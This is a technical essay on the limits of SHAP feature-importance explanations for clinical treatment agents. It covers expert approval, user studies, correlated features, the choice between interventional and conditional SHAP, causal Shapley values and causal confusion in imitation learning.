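Jeter and colleagues' first objection was that the importance scores identify only the features that account for the differences between the agent and the doctors. They imagined a "policy-X" that copies the doctors for most patients but withdraws treatment from those with many other illnesses. They wrote that the scores would then identify the other illnesses but not explain why the remaining patients are treated. The developers replied that the analysis was meant to find the sources of disagreement, and that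 policy-X shows why the method is appropriate.

Both sides seem to have misdescribed the method. The original caption, which Jeter and colleagues quote, describes models that predict what each policy does. Predicting where the two policies differ would be another task. The treatment example can show how much this matters. Suppose doctors treat patients who have low pressure and high lactate, and policy-X does the same except that it never treats the 20% of patients with many other illnesses. With all features independent and a perfect surrogate for each task, the global importances (from SHAP rather than a random forest) are:

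| What the surrogate predicts | Pressure | Lactate | Other illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether doctors treat | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Whether policy-X treats | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Whether the two differ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

Other illnesses come first only in the last row. The second row, which corresponds to the published method, gives information about the remaining patients, so Jeter and colleagues' objection is too strong. The developers are right that comparing the first two rows would point to the source of the disagreement.

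But the example is worse for the developers than they acknowledged. It is sensible for a doctor to consider other illnesses, so an expert who read the second row would probably approve of it. The expert could not tell from the row that policy-X withdraws treatment from some of the sickest patients. Jeter and colleagues have the better case on whether such scores can show that decisions are sensible, which is the question that matters for safety.

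The second disagreement was about whether the agent's plot and the doctors' plot should match. Jeter and colleagues wrote that they should be essentially identical, and that the visible differences came from the randomness of random forests. The developers answered that the plots should differ because the agent and the doctors sometimes make different decisions, so the forests were predicting different things. The developers are clearly right, as the first two rows of the table show. Jeter and colleagues' claim would make sense only if there were a single task, telling the two policies apart, which is how they had read the method. But a random forest gives somewhat different scores each time it is trained, and we can't tell from the developers' argument how much of the difference between the plots this explains.

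The third point was whether the scores explain individual doses. The developers conceded that the method "does not provide interpretability at the level of an individual patient", so the critics were right about this.

The last case was the patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours while Jeter and colleagues' rebuilt agent recommended no treatment. The developers objected that this was a single "cherry-picked" case from a very different model. Jeter and colleagues had used only patients who received both fluids and vasopressors, which left out many of the hardest decisions, those about whether to start treatment. The developers also questioned the case itself, because the patient's doctors had tolerated a pressure of 50 mm Hg for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressors. This suggests that something outside the data explained the doctors' decisions.

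The developers are right about the original AI Clinician on this point, because one patient's chart from a different agent can't show what the original would have done. The case still supports the narrower claim that a similar method can produce an agent that looks good on average but does something alarming in a particular case. Jeter and colleagues estimated that their agent would have achieved better survival than the doctors, yet it left a patient with dangerously low blood pressure untreated. Running the original agent on the same patient's record, or on every state with a blood pressure below 65, would have been a much better way to settle the matter than arguing about importance scores.

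### Why a plausible ranking is weak evidence

In intensive care, a doctor who is asked whether a feature makes sense can usually justify it, because almost any measurement has a real connection to the patient's condition. Heart rate reflects shock, pain, fever and the effects of drugs. Platelets fall in severe sepsis, and temperature tracks infection.

The direction of an effect is nearly as easy to justify. Lee and colleagues found that patients needed higher doses of dexmedetomidine, the drug their agent controls, when they also received propofol. They suggested that these patients may have been sicker or harder to sedate, that the two drugs may interact, or that more dexmedetomidine may be needed to counteract propofol's tendency to lower blood pressure. The last suggestion is strange, because their own introduction lists low blood pressure as a side effect of dexmedetomidine. The opposite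 finding would have been even easier to explain, because a patient already receiving one sedative needs less of another.

An agent's important features can look sensible and have a plausible explanation even when the agent has learned something wrong. Jeter and colleagues describe how this could happen with blood pressure. Within one four-hour period, a patient's blood pressure could collapse, then recover after a doctor started a vasopressor. The summary for that period might show normal pressure and a dose of vasopressor, so an agent could learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure. Blood pressure might then rank high, and experts would consider that sensible.

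Researchers often remove implausible features before they train the agent, which makes approval even easier to get. Zhang and colleagues started with 29 variables chosen from earlier studies and for clinical plausibility, and kept the 17 that best predicted death. If those 17 were ranked at random, an expert who objected only to gender would approve of the top four 76% of the time. In the real ranking, gender was in the top four, and the researchers still found the result reassuring.

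Expert approval is weak evidence that an agent is sound if experts approve of nearly every ranking. Suppose they would approve 95% of the rankings from sound agents and 85% of those from unsound ones. Someone who initially gave an agent a 50% chance of being sound should raise that to only 53% after the experts approve. These figures are made up, but the conclusion depends only on the ratio of the two approval rates. Disapproval would be stronger evidence, lowering the chance from 50% to 25%.

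Analysts can also choose an explanation method because its results look plausible. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, rebuilt the AI Clinician to study how doctors respond to it. To explain why a patient fell into one of the 750 categories, they compared several classifiers and several ways of measuring importance. They report in a footnote that boosted trees with SHAP gave more "clinically sensible explanations" than the alternatives. This is a reasonable way to choose a method for a display that doctors will read. But if an analyst chooses a method because its results look sensible, the fact that they look sensible is no longer evidence about the agent.

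### What user studies have found

People who work with these plots often trust them too much. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), the best-known study of this problem among data scientists, examined how they used two tools, including the SHAP package, by observing 11 of them at work and surveying 197 more. Many over-trusted and misused the tools, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed. Doctors probably wouldn't do better with the same charts, since even people who build models for a living had trouble with them. Kaur (2024) cites several later studies with similar results among both specialists and ordinary users.

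Sivaraman and colleagues' 2023 study is the closest to this subject. They showed 24 intensive-care clinicians four patients each: one with no advice, one with only the agent's recommendation, one with the recommendation and a SHAP chart of the five features that contributed most to the patient's category, and one with a chart of alternative treatments. On a seven-point scale, clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful with the SHAP chart than without it, and rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points more positive.

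Clinicians who saw the agent's advice chose the same treatment as the agent about 42% of the time, with or without an explanation, compared with 33% when they saw no advice. So the chart made the agent seem more useful without making clinicians much more likely to follow it. The study was small, and everyone saw the formats in the same order, so some of the increase may have come from familiarity with the tool.

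Some of these clinicians objected to what they saw. One had assumed that a recommendation depended on central venous pressure, and was surprised to find blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, in the chart. Another couldn't see why a low blood urea nitrogen should lead to fluids rather than vasopressors, and rejected the advice. Both were looking at one recommendation for one patient, which gives an expert something much more definite to disagree with than a list of features averaged over thousands of patients.

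Studies outside medicine have had similar results. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) tested explanations based on Shapley values in fraud detection, using 3,735 interactions with 37 participants, including professional analysts. The explanations consistently raised participants' confidence but did not improve their performance. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reviews earlier experiments, including one by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants. People who saw an explanation with each recommendation were more likely to accept the recommendation, even when it was wrong.

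*The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts what explanations should provide under European data-protection law. One participant said that SHAP made the model understandable, but others called the plot "uninformative" or too difficult, and two thought it might mislead people. Neither trusting nor distrusting the format helps much in judging an agent, because neither reaction depends on whether the agent is sound.

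Experts may also favour whichever explanation matches their own beliefs. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) describes interviews with 21 educators, who ranked the features they thought distinguished passing students from failing ones and chose which of three methods gave the explanation they trusted most. SHAP and LIME, another attribution method, each got 30% of the votes, and a third method got 40%. The educators had different beliefs about what makes students succeed, and they trusted the explanations that matched those beliefs. A different group of educators could have endorsed a different method for the same model.

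Doctors disagree at least as much about sepsis. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians up to six cases each, with 14 to 16 possible treatments per case. A panel of five sepsis experts had scored every treatment beforehand. Without AI advice, the physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, and together they chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per case. The researchers deliberately picked difficult cases, and doctors would agree more often about ordinary patients. But if an agent's designers ask one or two colleagues whether its reasoning is sensible, the answer may depend heavily on which colleagues they ask.

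The same experiment gives some reason to value expert judgement when the question is specific. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose an optimal one in 56.3% of decisions, though always following the recommendation would have given only 31.8%. They often improved a poor recommendation by changing it slightly. Their advantage over physicians without advice was not statistically significant, so the recommendations may not have helped them. Still, they were fairly good at resisting bad advice about a particular patient. An analyst with limited expert time may learn more from showing doctors what the agent would do for 20 patients than from showing them one ranking.

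### Writing down expectations first

Experts can make their judgement more informative by committing to it before anyone computes a SHAP value. They should write down which features they expect to matter, which direction each effect should take, which features should have no effect, and what result would count against the agent. For the treatment example, the document could be very short:

| Feature | Expected effect | What would count against the agent |
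|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | Low pressure makes treatment more likely, mainly when lactate is high | The opposite direction, or an effect mainly when lactate is normal |
| Lactate | High lactate makes treatment more likely, mainly when pressure is low | The opposite direction, or an effect mainly when pressure is normal |
| Night shift | None | Any effect |

The reversed agent fails this test because its effects go in the wrong direction, and the lenient agent fails because blood pressure has its main effect when lactate is normal. Both agents would have passed if judged by the feature ranking alone, so the analyst also needs to check the directions and combinations with dependence plots or interaction values.

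For a real agent, the list would be longer and less certain. Experts assessing a steroid agent might expect high blood sugar to reduce the dose, because steroids raise blood sugar further. They might also decide that gender should have no effect unless someone can give a medical reason in advance. Zhang and colleagues' result would then have been a failed prediction to investigate. The experts would also have to decide how large an effect must be to count, since a surrogate trained on limited data will rarely give an unwanted feature an effect of exactly zero.

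Forbidden features also deserve a direct check. Kalimouttou and colleagues compared their agent's recommendations across groups defined by sex, race and age, and found no significant differences. This comparison doesn't prove that the agent ignores those characteristics, because opposite effects in different patients could cancel out. But it uses the recommendations themselves, so it doesn't depend on how SHAP divides credit among the features.

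Several experts should write their lists separately before comparing them. If half of them expect lactate to matter and half don't, no result for lactate can confirm that the agent is sensible, and it is better to know this beforehand. The analyst should also fix the surrogate, the SHAP mode, the background data and the test states in advance, because the educators' case shows that people who state their expectations first can still choose the explanation that agrees with them.

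Advance predictions can fail even when the agent is sound. Vital signs tend to change together, so SHAP may give one of them credit that the experts expected another to get. The agent may also have found something useful that doctors don't know. A failed prediction is therefore a reason to investigate. A test that 70% of sound agents and 10% of unsound ones would pass is still far better than ordinary approval. In the earlier calculation, passing it would raise the chance that the agent is sound from 50% to about 88%.

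### Hiding the real ranking among false ones

A second remedy is to check whether experts can tell the real ranking from a false one. The analyst makes 19 copies of the ranking with the feature names shuffled, mixes in the original and asks a panel to rate how sensible each list is, without revealing that only one is real. If the real ranking is unrelated to what the experts believe, it has a 1 in 20 chance of getting the highest average rating. Adding more shuffled lists reduces this chance. Adding experts makes the average steadier but doesn't reduce the chance, because doctors with similar training tend to prefer the same list, even if it looks sensible only by luck.

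If the real list doesn't stand out, the experts' approval of it was very weak evidence that the policy is sensible. If it does stand out, the evidence is still modest, because most doctors could distinguish a ranking led by blood pressure and lactate from one led by height and potassium, and a bad agent could easily produce the first.

Harder comparisons are more useful. The analyst could train a second agent with the reward reversed, so that it learns to bring about the outcomes the first one avoids, and show the experts charts for both. For the treatment agent and its reversed version, experts could only guess which was which from the rankings, but they would find it easy to tell from beeswarm plots. The analyst could also compare the agent with the doctors in Lee and colleagues' study. If experts can't tell the doctors' chart from the agent's, the charts don't show them why one policy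 gives about twice as much sedative as the other.

The analyst can also measure how readily the experts approve by showing half of them the real ranking and half a shuffled one, then asking all of them whether the top features make sense. The two approval rates give rough estimates of the kind of figures assumed earlier as 95% and 85%, at least for unsound rankings of this simple type. Asking for written reasons would also show how many experts can give a convincing medical explanation for a shuffled ranking. The analyst should tell the experts afterwards which ranking they saw, partly as a courtesy and partly because it may make them more careful next time.

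## When features are correlated

When two features carry much the same information, SHAP may credit either one or split the credit between them, depending on how the analyst computed the values and which classifier training happened to produce. An expert panel can judge only the resulting ranking. Such features are common in clinical data. Low blood pressure and high lactate, for example, tend to occur in the same patients. Other features overlap by definition. In Kalimouttou and colleagues' vasopressin study, two of the top four features were the norepinephrine dose and the SOFA score, which doctors calculate partly from that dose.

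### An agent that ignores lactate

Suppose a new version of the treatment agent gives the drug whenever blood pressure is low and ignores lactate. Each warning sign is still present half the time, but lactate now agrees with pressure in 90% of states, meaning that both signs are present or both are absent. The surrogate classifier has learned the agent's rule exactly. For a patient with low pressure and high lactate, the coalition values are:

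| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pressure only | 1 | 1 |
| Lactate only | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Pressure and lactate | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs, because half of all background states have low pressure, but 90% of those with high lactate do. Interventional SHAP therefore gives pressure 0.5 and lactate 0, while conditional SHAP gives

$$\phi_{\text{pressure}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.9) = 0.3 \qquad \phi_{\text{lactate}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0.2$$

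Over all states, the conditional version gives pressure a global importance of 0.34 and lactate 0.2. A doctor who saw lactate ranked second would probably be reassured, even though this agent never uses it. The same effect can make a sound agent look bad. If sicker patients tended to arrive at night, conditional SHAP would give night shift some importance even if the agent ignored it.

### Exact copies

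Now suppose lactate agrees with pressure in every state. A classifier that uses only pressure, one that uses only lactate and one that averages the two all match every recorded action. For the patient with both signs, their SHAP values for pressure and lactate are:

| What the classifier uses | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Lactate | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
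| Average of the two | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

Interventional SHAP describes each classifier correctly, but the data give no reason to prefer one classifier to another. The random seed or the order of the columns may have determined which one the analyst got. Conditional SHAP gives the same values for both classifiers, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

A short calculation shows where the interventional split comes from. Let $a$ be the classifier's output for a patient with low pressure and normal lactate, and $b$ its output for a patient with normal pressure and high lactate. For any classifier that matches the recorded actions, the values for the patient with both signs are

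$$\phi_{\text{pressure}} = \tfrac{1}{4}(1 + a - b) \qquad \phi_{\text{lactate}} = \tfrac{1}{4}(1 - a + b)$$

So the split depends entirely on two predictions about patients who never occur in the data. Measuring fidelity on test states can't show whether those predictions match what the agent would do.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are collinear (strongly linearly correlated), no ranking can at once reflect the individual model, stay the same when the model is retrained, and put every pair of features in order. Conditional SHAP has the same problem if the features have equal causal effects. An analyst who wants a stable ranking has to report some features as tied.

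### The dispute over which form to use

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the interventional form with an example almost identical to the one above. Their model returns its first input and ignores the second, which is always a copy of the first. Conditional SHAP gives the ignored input a nonzero value, which they consider wrong. Their argument depends on the difference between changing a patient and changing an entry in a table. To find out how an entry affects the output, the analyst should change it and leave the distribution of the other entries as it was. This requires no knowledge of what causes what in the patient, only that a model's inputs cause its output. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the simplification in the original SHAP software was the right method, and that researchers who try to improve it by estimating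 conditional averages make it worse.

The main objection to interventional SHAP is that changing entries separately can create impossible states. Under the original scoring rules, a patient on norepinephrine has a SOFA score of at least 3, but interventional SHAP will combine a high norepinephrine dose with a score of 0 from another patient. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a model with three features, the third of which is the product of the other two. Almost every combination that interventional SHAP tries breaks this relationship. The model was not trained on such inputs, so its outputs for them reveal little about what it learned, yet those outputs affect the explanation. Someone could exploit this by building a model that discriminates against real people but behaves fairly on the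 artificial combinations.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested how badly this can distort SHAP values. They generated data with 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden yes/no value. In 1% of cases, the outliers, the first five features indicated the opposite value from the other 15. They trained a model that detected the outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should have given those five features the largest values. Interventional SHAP failed to do so for a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and for two thirds at the highest. It mixes features from different rows, which created new outliers and distorted the comparison. Conditional SHAP failed far less often. Explanations of an agent could go wrong in the same way if the agent responds to a mismatch between features, such as blood pressure that stays low despite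 a high dose of norepinephrine.

Frye and colleagues also trained a network to predict income from census data, then adjusted it to remove its dependence on sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions for 98.5% of people, but its overall interventional SHAP value for sex was zero. The conditional values for the two networks were similar. Frye and colleagues see this as a way to hide discrimination, and they are right if the audit is about which people get which outcomes. But the zero may also correctly describe what the adjusted network relies on, because the network may ignore the entry for sex and get the same information from other features.

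Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, also defend the conditional form. In a simulation with ten correlated features, the average error was 1.182 for the ordinary version of KernelSHAP and 1.181 for path-dependent TreeSHAP, compared with 0.199 for the best of their own methods. In a simpler test with three features, KernelSHAP was less accurate than their methods once the correlation exceeded 0.05. They measured error against exact conditional values, so the simulations show that common software estimates conditional SHAP badly when features are correlated. Someone who agrees with Janzing and colleagues would reply that conditional SHAP is the wrong quantity to estimate.

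Another weakness of conditional SHAP, demonstrated by Kumar and colleagues, is that adding a redundant feature changes the other features' values. In the original treatment example, where the agent requires both signs and they are independent, pressure and lactate get 0.375 each for a patient with both. If the analyst's table lists lactate twice, in two different units, the conditional values become 0.417 for pressure and 0.167 for each lactate column. The agent hasn't changed, but pressure now appears two and a half times as important as either lactate column, and the two lactate values add up to only 0.333. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two forms of SHAP a catch-22.

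Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP values depends on the purpose. In their first experiment, a model predicted whether borrowers would default. Each applicant could change up to ten features to the average value, starting with those that had the largest SHAP values. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much more than following the conditional one, because some features that conditional SHAP ranked highly had little effect on the model. In the second experiment, they simulated a response to a cancer drug that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, then fitted a Lasso model, which tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes, because conditional SHAP gave credit to genes that the model had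 dropped.

A policy review resembles both experiments. The analyst can compute SHAP values only for the surrogate, and this favours the interventional form. But the analyst wants to learn about the agent that produced the data, as the biologists wanted to learn about the genes. For the relevance claim, interventional SHAP is the better default because, like the definition of reliance, it concerns what happens when inputs change separately. Conditional SHAP is still useful because it can pick out features that the agent might be using but the surrogate happened to drop. A large gap between the two results suggests that correlation is affecting them. Sarpong and Commey recommend that every paper state which form it uses.

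Explanations that seem more realistic are not a good reason to choose the conditional form. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, the conditional form was one of the forms that raised fraud analysts' confidence but not their accuracy. It is also harder to estimate. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) provides confidence intervals for conditional importance, which packages such as shapr had lacked.

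With agents, the analyst must also choose which states the correlations should come from. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, point out that earlier researchers who applied the SHAP package directly to policies had implicitly assumed independent features. Their conditional version fills in unknown features from the states that the agent's policy leads to. An analyst with only hospital records has the correlations produced by doctors' treatment, which could be quite different from those the agent's policy would produce.

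### Adding causal knowledge

Neither form takes account of why two features are correlated. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, propose a third coalition value that does:

$$v_{\text{causal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid \mathrm{do}(X_S = x_S)\big]$$

The "do" means that someone sets the known features to these values, and the other features respond as they would in the real world. In the example with 90% agreement, the result depends on how lactate and pressure are causally related. If low pressure causes high lactate, or an infection causes both, then raising a patient's lactate would not change the pressure. The coalition value for lactate is then 0.5, and the SHAP values are 0.5 for pressure and 0 for lactate, as in the interventional form. If high lactate caused the low pressure, the coalition value would be 0.9, and the SHAP values would be 0.3 for pressure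 and 0.2 for lactate.

Causal Shapley values can credit a feature that the model doesn't use if that feature affects one it does use. Heskes and colleagues imagine a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature, and two days at 13°C, one in autumn and one in winter. Interventional SHAP gives the same attributions for both days. Causal Shapley values also give the season some credit, because 13°C is warm for winter and cool for autumn. The method separates a feature's direct effect on the model from its indirect effect through other features. Someone checking what an agent relies on needs the direct effect, while the indirect effect is more useful for explaining why certain patients are treated.

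A related distinction is between explaining the agent's action and explaining the patient's outcome. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) notes that causal Shapley values explain a model's output, while a similar method, do-Shapley, explains the real-world quantity the model predicts. For a treatment policy, causal Shapley values could explain why the agent gave the drug, and do-Shapley could explain why the patient recovered.

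Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how a feature can be useful for prediction without having any causal connection to the target. Their example is a glucose test for diabetes taken by patients who ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. Both diabetes and a large breakfast raise glucose. Among patients with the same high reading, those who ate more are less likely to have diabetes, because breakfast explains the reading. Shapley values based only on the data suggest that eating carbohydrates lowers the risk of diabetes. The same error could easily occur with a surrogate that lacks one of the agent's inputs. Suppose an agent gives insulin to everyone with a confirmed diagnosis, and the analyst's table contains glucose and breakfast but not the diagnosis. A good surrogate would use breakfast to interpret the glucose reading, and a large breakfast would get a negative SHAP value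 for giving insulin, although the agent has no information about breakfast.

All these methods require a causal graph, a diagram of which features affect which. *Causal SHAP* (2025) estimates one from the data with the PC algorithm, which tests whether features remain associated once others are known. This may work for some datasets but can fail badly on recorded decisions.

### Why recorded decisions are a hard case

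An agent's actions affect the states it meets next, so a state's features often contain traces of earlier actions. Suppose the agent that treats on low pressure alone makes a decision every hour, and a patient's pressure category stays the same from one hour to the next 90% of the time. The previous action then matches the current pressure in 90% of states, just as lactate did. If the analyst includes the previous action as a feature, conditional SHAP gives it 0.2 for a patient who has low pressure and was treated an hour ago. If the drug usually restores normal pressure within the hour, the correlation may reverse. A drug's effects can be as informative as the dose itself. Heart rate ranked near the top for Lee and colleagues' sedation agent, and dexmedetomidine slows the heart, so heart rate may partly have reflected earlier doses.

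Researchers have studied this problem most closely in imitation learning, where a model learns to copy an expert from recordings. A surrogate classifier likewise learns to copy the agent. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a model that learns to drive from video showing a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the driver's braking in the recordings very well. It fails on the road because the light doesn't come on until the car is already braking. A model that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake for pedestrians, and drives better.

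"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" reproduced the effect in two control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and three Atari games. In each task, two identical networks learned from the same recordings of an expert. One also received the expert's previous action, which appeared as a number on the screen in the Atari games. Both networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly in recordings they hadn't seen. When they took control, the network with the extra information either needed many more recordings to do as well as the other or failed completely. In Pong, it played worse even though it predicted the expert's actions better.

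De Haan and colleagues also cite results from Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in a realistic video game with or without information about the car's recent path:

| Measure | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions needed | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

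A SHAP analyst would normally choose the network in the first column because it predicts the recorded actions better. Its SHAP values could then give much of the credit to the recent path, which would be correct for the network but might be wrong for the driver it copied. Neither form of SHAP can correct this, because the mistake is in what the surrogate learned.

Statistics computed from the recordings also aren't enough to tell which features the expert used. In MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues measured how many bits of information each feature gave about the expert's action. The two features that the expert used gave 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the previous action, which the expert didn't use, gave 0.654, so a ranking by this measure would put the irrelevant feature second. Once the previous state and action were known, all three features gave less than 0.03 bits, because the past almost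 entirely determines the game's next state. The PC algorithm would therefore identify none of the three as an influence on the expert. It relies on the assumption that a real cause still provides information after the past is known, which is false in many decision problems.

Their remedy was to train one network that could act with any subset of the features hidden, then find the right subset by experiment. They either let versions with different features hidden act and compared the rewards, or asked the expert what it would do in states where the versions disagreed. Both methods identified the true causes in MountainCar and Hopper, and comparing rewards took only tens of episodes. Asking the expert didn't work in the Atari games, but it suits surrogates well because the expert is then the agent itself. The analyst can usually run the agent on as many states as necessary, whereas a human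 expert is slow and expensive to question. Comparing rewards is less suitable, as the LunarLander surrogates showed.

Later researchers have mostly studied special cases. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies models that learn to repeat the previous action, and *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of human experts' gaze to steer the model towards relevant parts of the image. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), nobody has shown that a remedy for one case transfers to another, except for repeatedly consulting the expert, which is demanding. It also notes that some researchers attribute the failures to a shift in the states the model encounters, rather than to confusion about causes. The danger for someone interpreting a surrogate is the same under either explanation.

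The agent may also have learned a shortcut of this kind, especially if it was trained to imitate doctors. For example, much of the close agreement between Lan and colleagues' imitating agent and doctors could have come from the agent continuing whatever the doctors were already doing. So when traces of earlier treatment rank highly, the surrogate may have taken a shortcut that the agent didn't, or the agent may have a serious fault that SHAP has revealed. The only way to tell is to check how the agent behaves in states where the shortcut fails.

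### Checks for correlated features

The analyst should first find out which features are correlated. Aas and colleagues measure this with Kendall's $\tau$, which compares every pair of cases and checks whether the case with the higher value of one feature also has the higher value of the other. $\tau$ is 1 if it always does, −1 if it never does, and about 0 if the features are unrelated. They define the distance between two features as $1 - |\tau|$ and repeatedly merge the closest groups, where the distance between two groups is the distance between their least similar members. In a dataset on mortgage defaults, this sorted 28 features into 12 groups. For an agent, the analyst should also include previous actions and the time since the episode began in this comparison, even if the surrogate doesn't use them.

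Comparing features in pairs can miss relationships. In Kumar and colleagues' example, the third feature is completely determined by the first two, yet its correlation with each of them is zero. Training a model to predict each feature from all the others would reveal this dependence.

The analyst can then report one SHAP value per group by adding the values of its members. In the example with 90% agreement, the values for pressure and lactate add to 0.5 under either form of SHAP. They also add to 0.5 for all three classifiers in the example with exact copies. As when combining actions, the analyst has to add the signed values before taking any absolute value. For a patient with low pressure and normal lactate, the conditional values are 0.7 and −0.2, which add to 0.5, while adding their absolute values would give 0.9.

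Grouping doesn't always make the two forms agree. For one borrower in the mortgage data, the same group of features raised the predicted risk the most under conditional SHAP and lowered it the most under ordinary KernelSHAP. Adding up the values within a group can also leave some of the distortion, as with the two lactate columns, whose values summed to 0.333 instead of 0.375. It is better to treat the group as a single feature throughout the calculation, so that all its members are known or unknown together, which restores the lactate group's value to 0.375.

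A group value doesn't show which feature in the group matters. That is acceptable if every feature in it is a sensible reason for the decision. If the group contains both low blood pressure and the previous vasopressor dose, the total doesn't show whether the agent is responding to the patient or repeating the previous dose. Lee and colleagues' principal components, which are uncorrelated by construction, have the same drawback.

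A third check is to drop a feature, retrain the surrogate and measure how much fidelity falls. In the example with 90% agreement, dropping lactate has no effect, while dropping pressure lowers fidelity from 100% to 90%. With exact copies, dropping either feature alone has no effect, so both appear useless, but dropping them together lowers fidelity to 50%. It is therefore worth dropping whole groups as well as single features. Frye and colleagues applied this idea to every subset of ten features, training 1,024 random forests to predict whether people had used LSD. Each feature's average contribution to accuracy closely matched its conditional SHAP value for a single forest.

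Like conditional SHAP, refitting measures how much a feature helps to predict the actions, which may differ from how much the agent uses it. In the driving results, removing the recent path made the recorded actions harder to predict, but the network without it drove almost twice as far. If fidelity doesn't fall when the surrogate is refitted without a feature, the surrogate doesn't need that feature. If fidelity does fall, the agent may be using the feature, or the feature may carry information about something else that the agent uses.

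The most informative check is to collect states in which the two features disagree. If lactate agrees with pressure in 90% of 1,000 recorded states, they disagree in about 100. In those states, the agent that ignores lactate treats every patient with low pressure and normal lactate, and no patient with normal pressure and high lactate, which rules out lactate as its reason. With 99% agreement there would be only about ten such states, so the analyst may have to search for more. Real patients are better than invented ones, and patients with liver failure can provide some of these states, because the liver clears lactate from the blood and its failure can raise lactate without lowering blood pressure. If the analyst adds enough of these states to make all four combinations equally common, the features become independent and both forms of SHAP give pressure 0.5 and lactate 0. The new sample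 no longer represents ordinary patients, so the analyst should use it to decide between the two features and keep the original sample for measuring overall importance.

In a simulator, the analyst can break the link with past actions by starting episodes from unusual states. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the starting state to find features that don't influence an expert. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never discards a feature that does influence the expert. Hospital records allow a weaker version of this test, because the first state of each stay usually comes before any dose that the agent could be copying.

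## When the values change from one analysis to the next

Repeating a SHAP analysis usually gives a somewhat different feature ranking. One reason is that retraining the surrogate classifier can move credit between correlated features, but rankings also change when features are independent. Two analyses can differ in seven ways. To measure the effect of one, the analyst varies it several times and keeps the other six fixed.

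| What changes | How to measure its effect |
|---|---|
| Sampled coalitions | Rerun SHAP on the same classifier with new random seeds |
| Background data | Draw new background samples |
| Test sample | Resample the test episodes and average the SHAP values again |
| Training of the classifier | Refit it with new seeds and resampled training episodes |
| Model family | Fit another kind of classifier with similar fidelity |
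| Encoding of the features | Refit with a feature in another form, such as bands instead of exact values |
| Training of the agent | Train the agent again and repeat the whole analysis |

Only the last row can show a difference between agents. The agent stays the same in the other six, so any change in the ranking there comes from the analysis.

Measuring the sources of variation separately shows where more work would help. If lactate moves between second and third place when only the background changes, but between second and ninth when the analyst retrains the classifier, a larger background will do little to stabilize its rank.

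### Coalitions, background data and test states

TreeSHAP doesn't sample coalitions, so the first source of variation disappears if the surrogate is made of trees. For methods that do sample them, Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, provide a test of whether the features at the top of a ranking could be there by chance. It compares the top feature with every other feature and accepts its rank only if it is clearly ahead of them all. It then does the same for the second feature, and so on, stopping at the first failure. They ran the test 50 times on each of 30 cases from five datasets, and the share of runs with a wrongly accepted rank never exceeded the chosen error rate. But the test often accepted few ranks or none. In more than a quarter of cases from the German credit data, with the error rate set at 5%, it couldn't confirm even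 the top feature.

They also estimate how many samples it takes to separate two features. If each SHAP value is an average of $n$ sampled contributions, the number needed is about

$$n = \left(\frac{z}{\phi_i - \phi_j}\right)^2 \left(\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2\right)$$

Here $\phi_i$ and $\phi_j$ are the two SHAP values, $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are the standard deviations of the individual contributions, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 5% error rate. Features with close SHAP values take many samples to rank. With standard deviations of 0.2, a difference of 0.02 takes about 770 samples per feature, and a difference of 0.01 takes about 3,070. The guarantee covers only sampling error for one fixed model.

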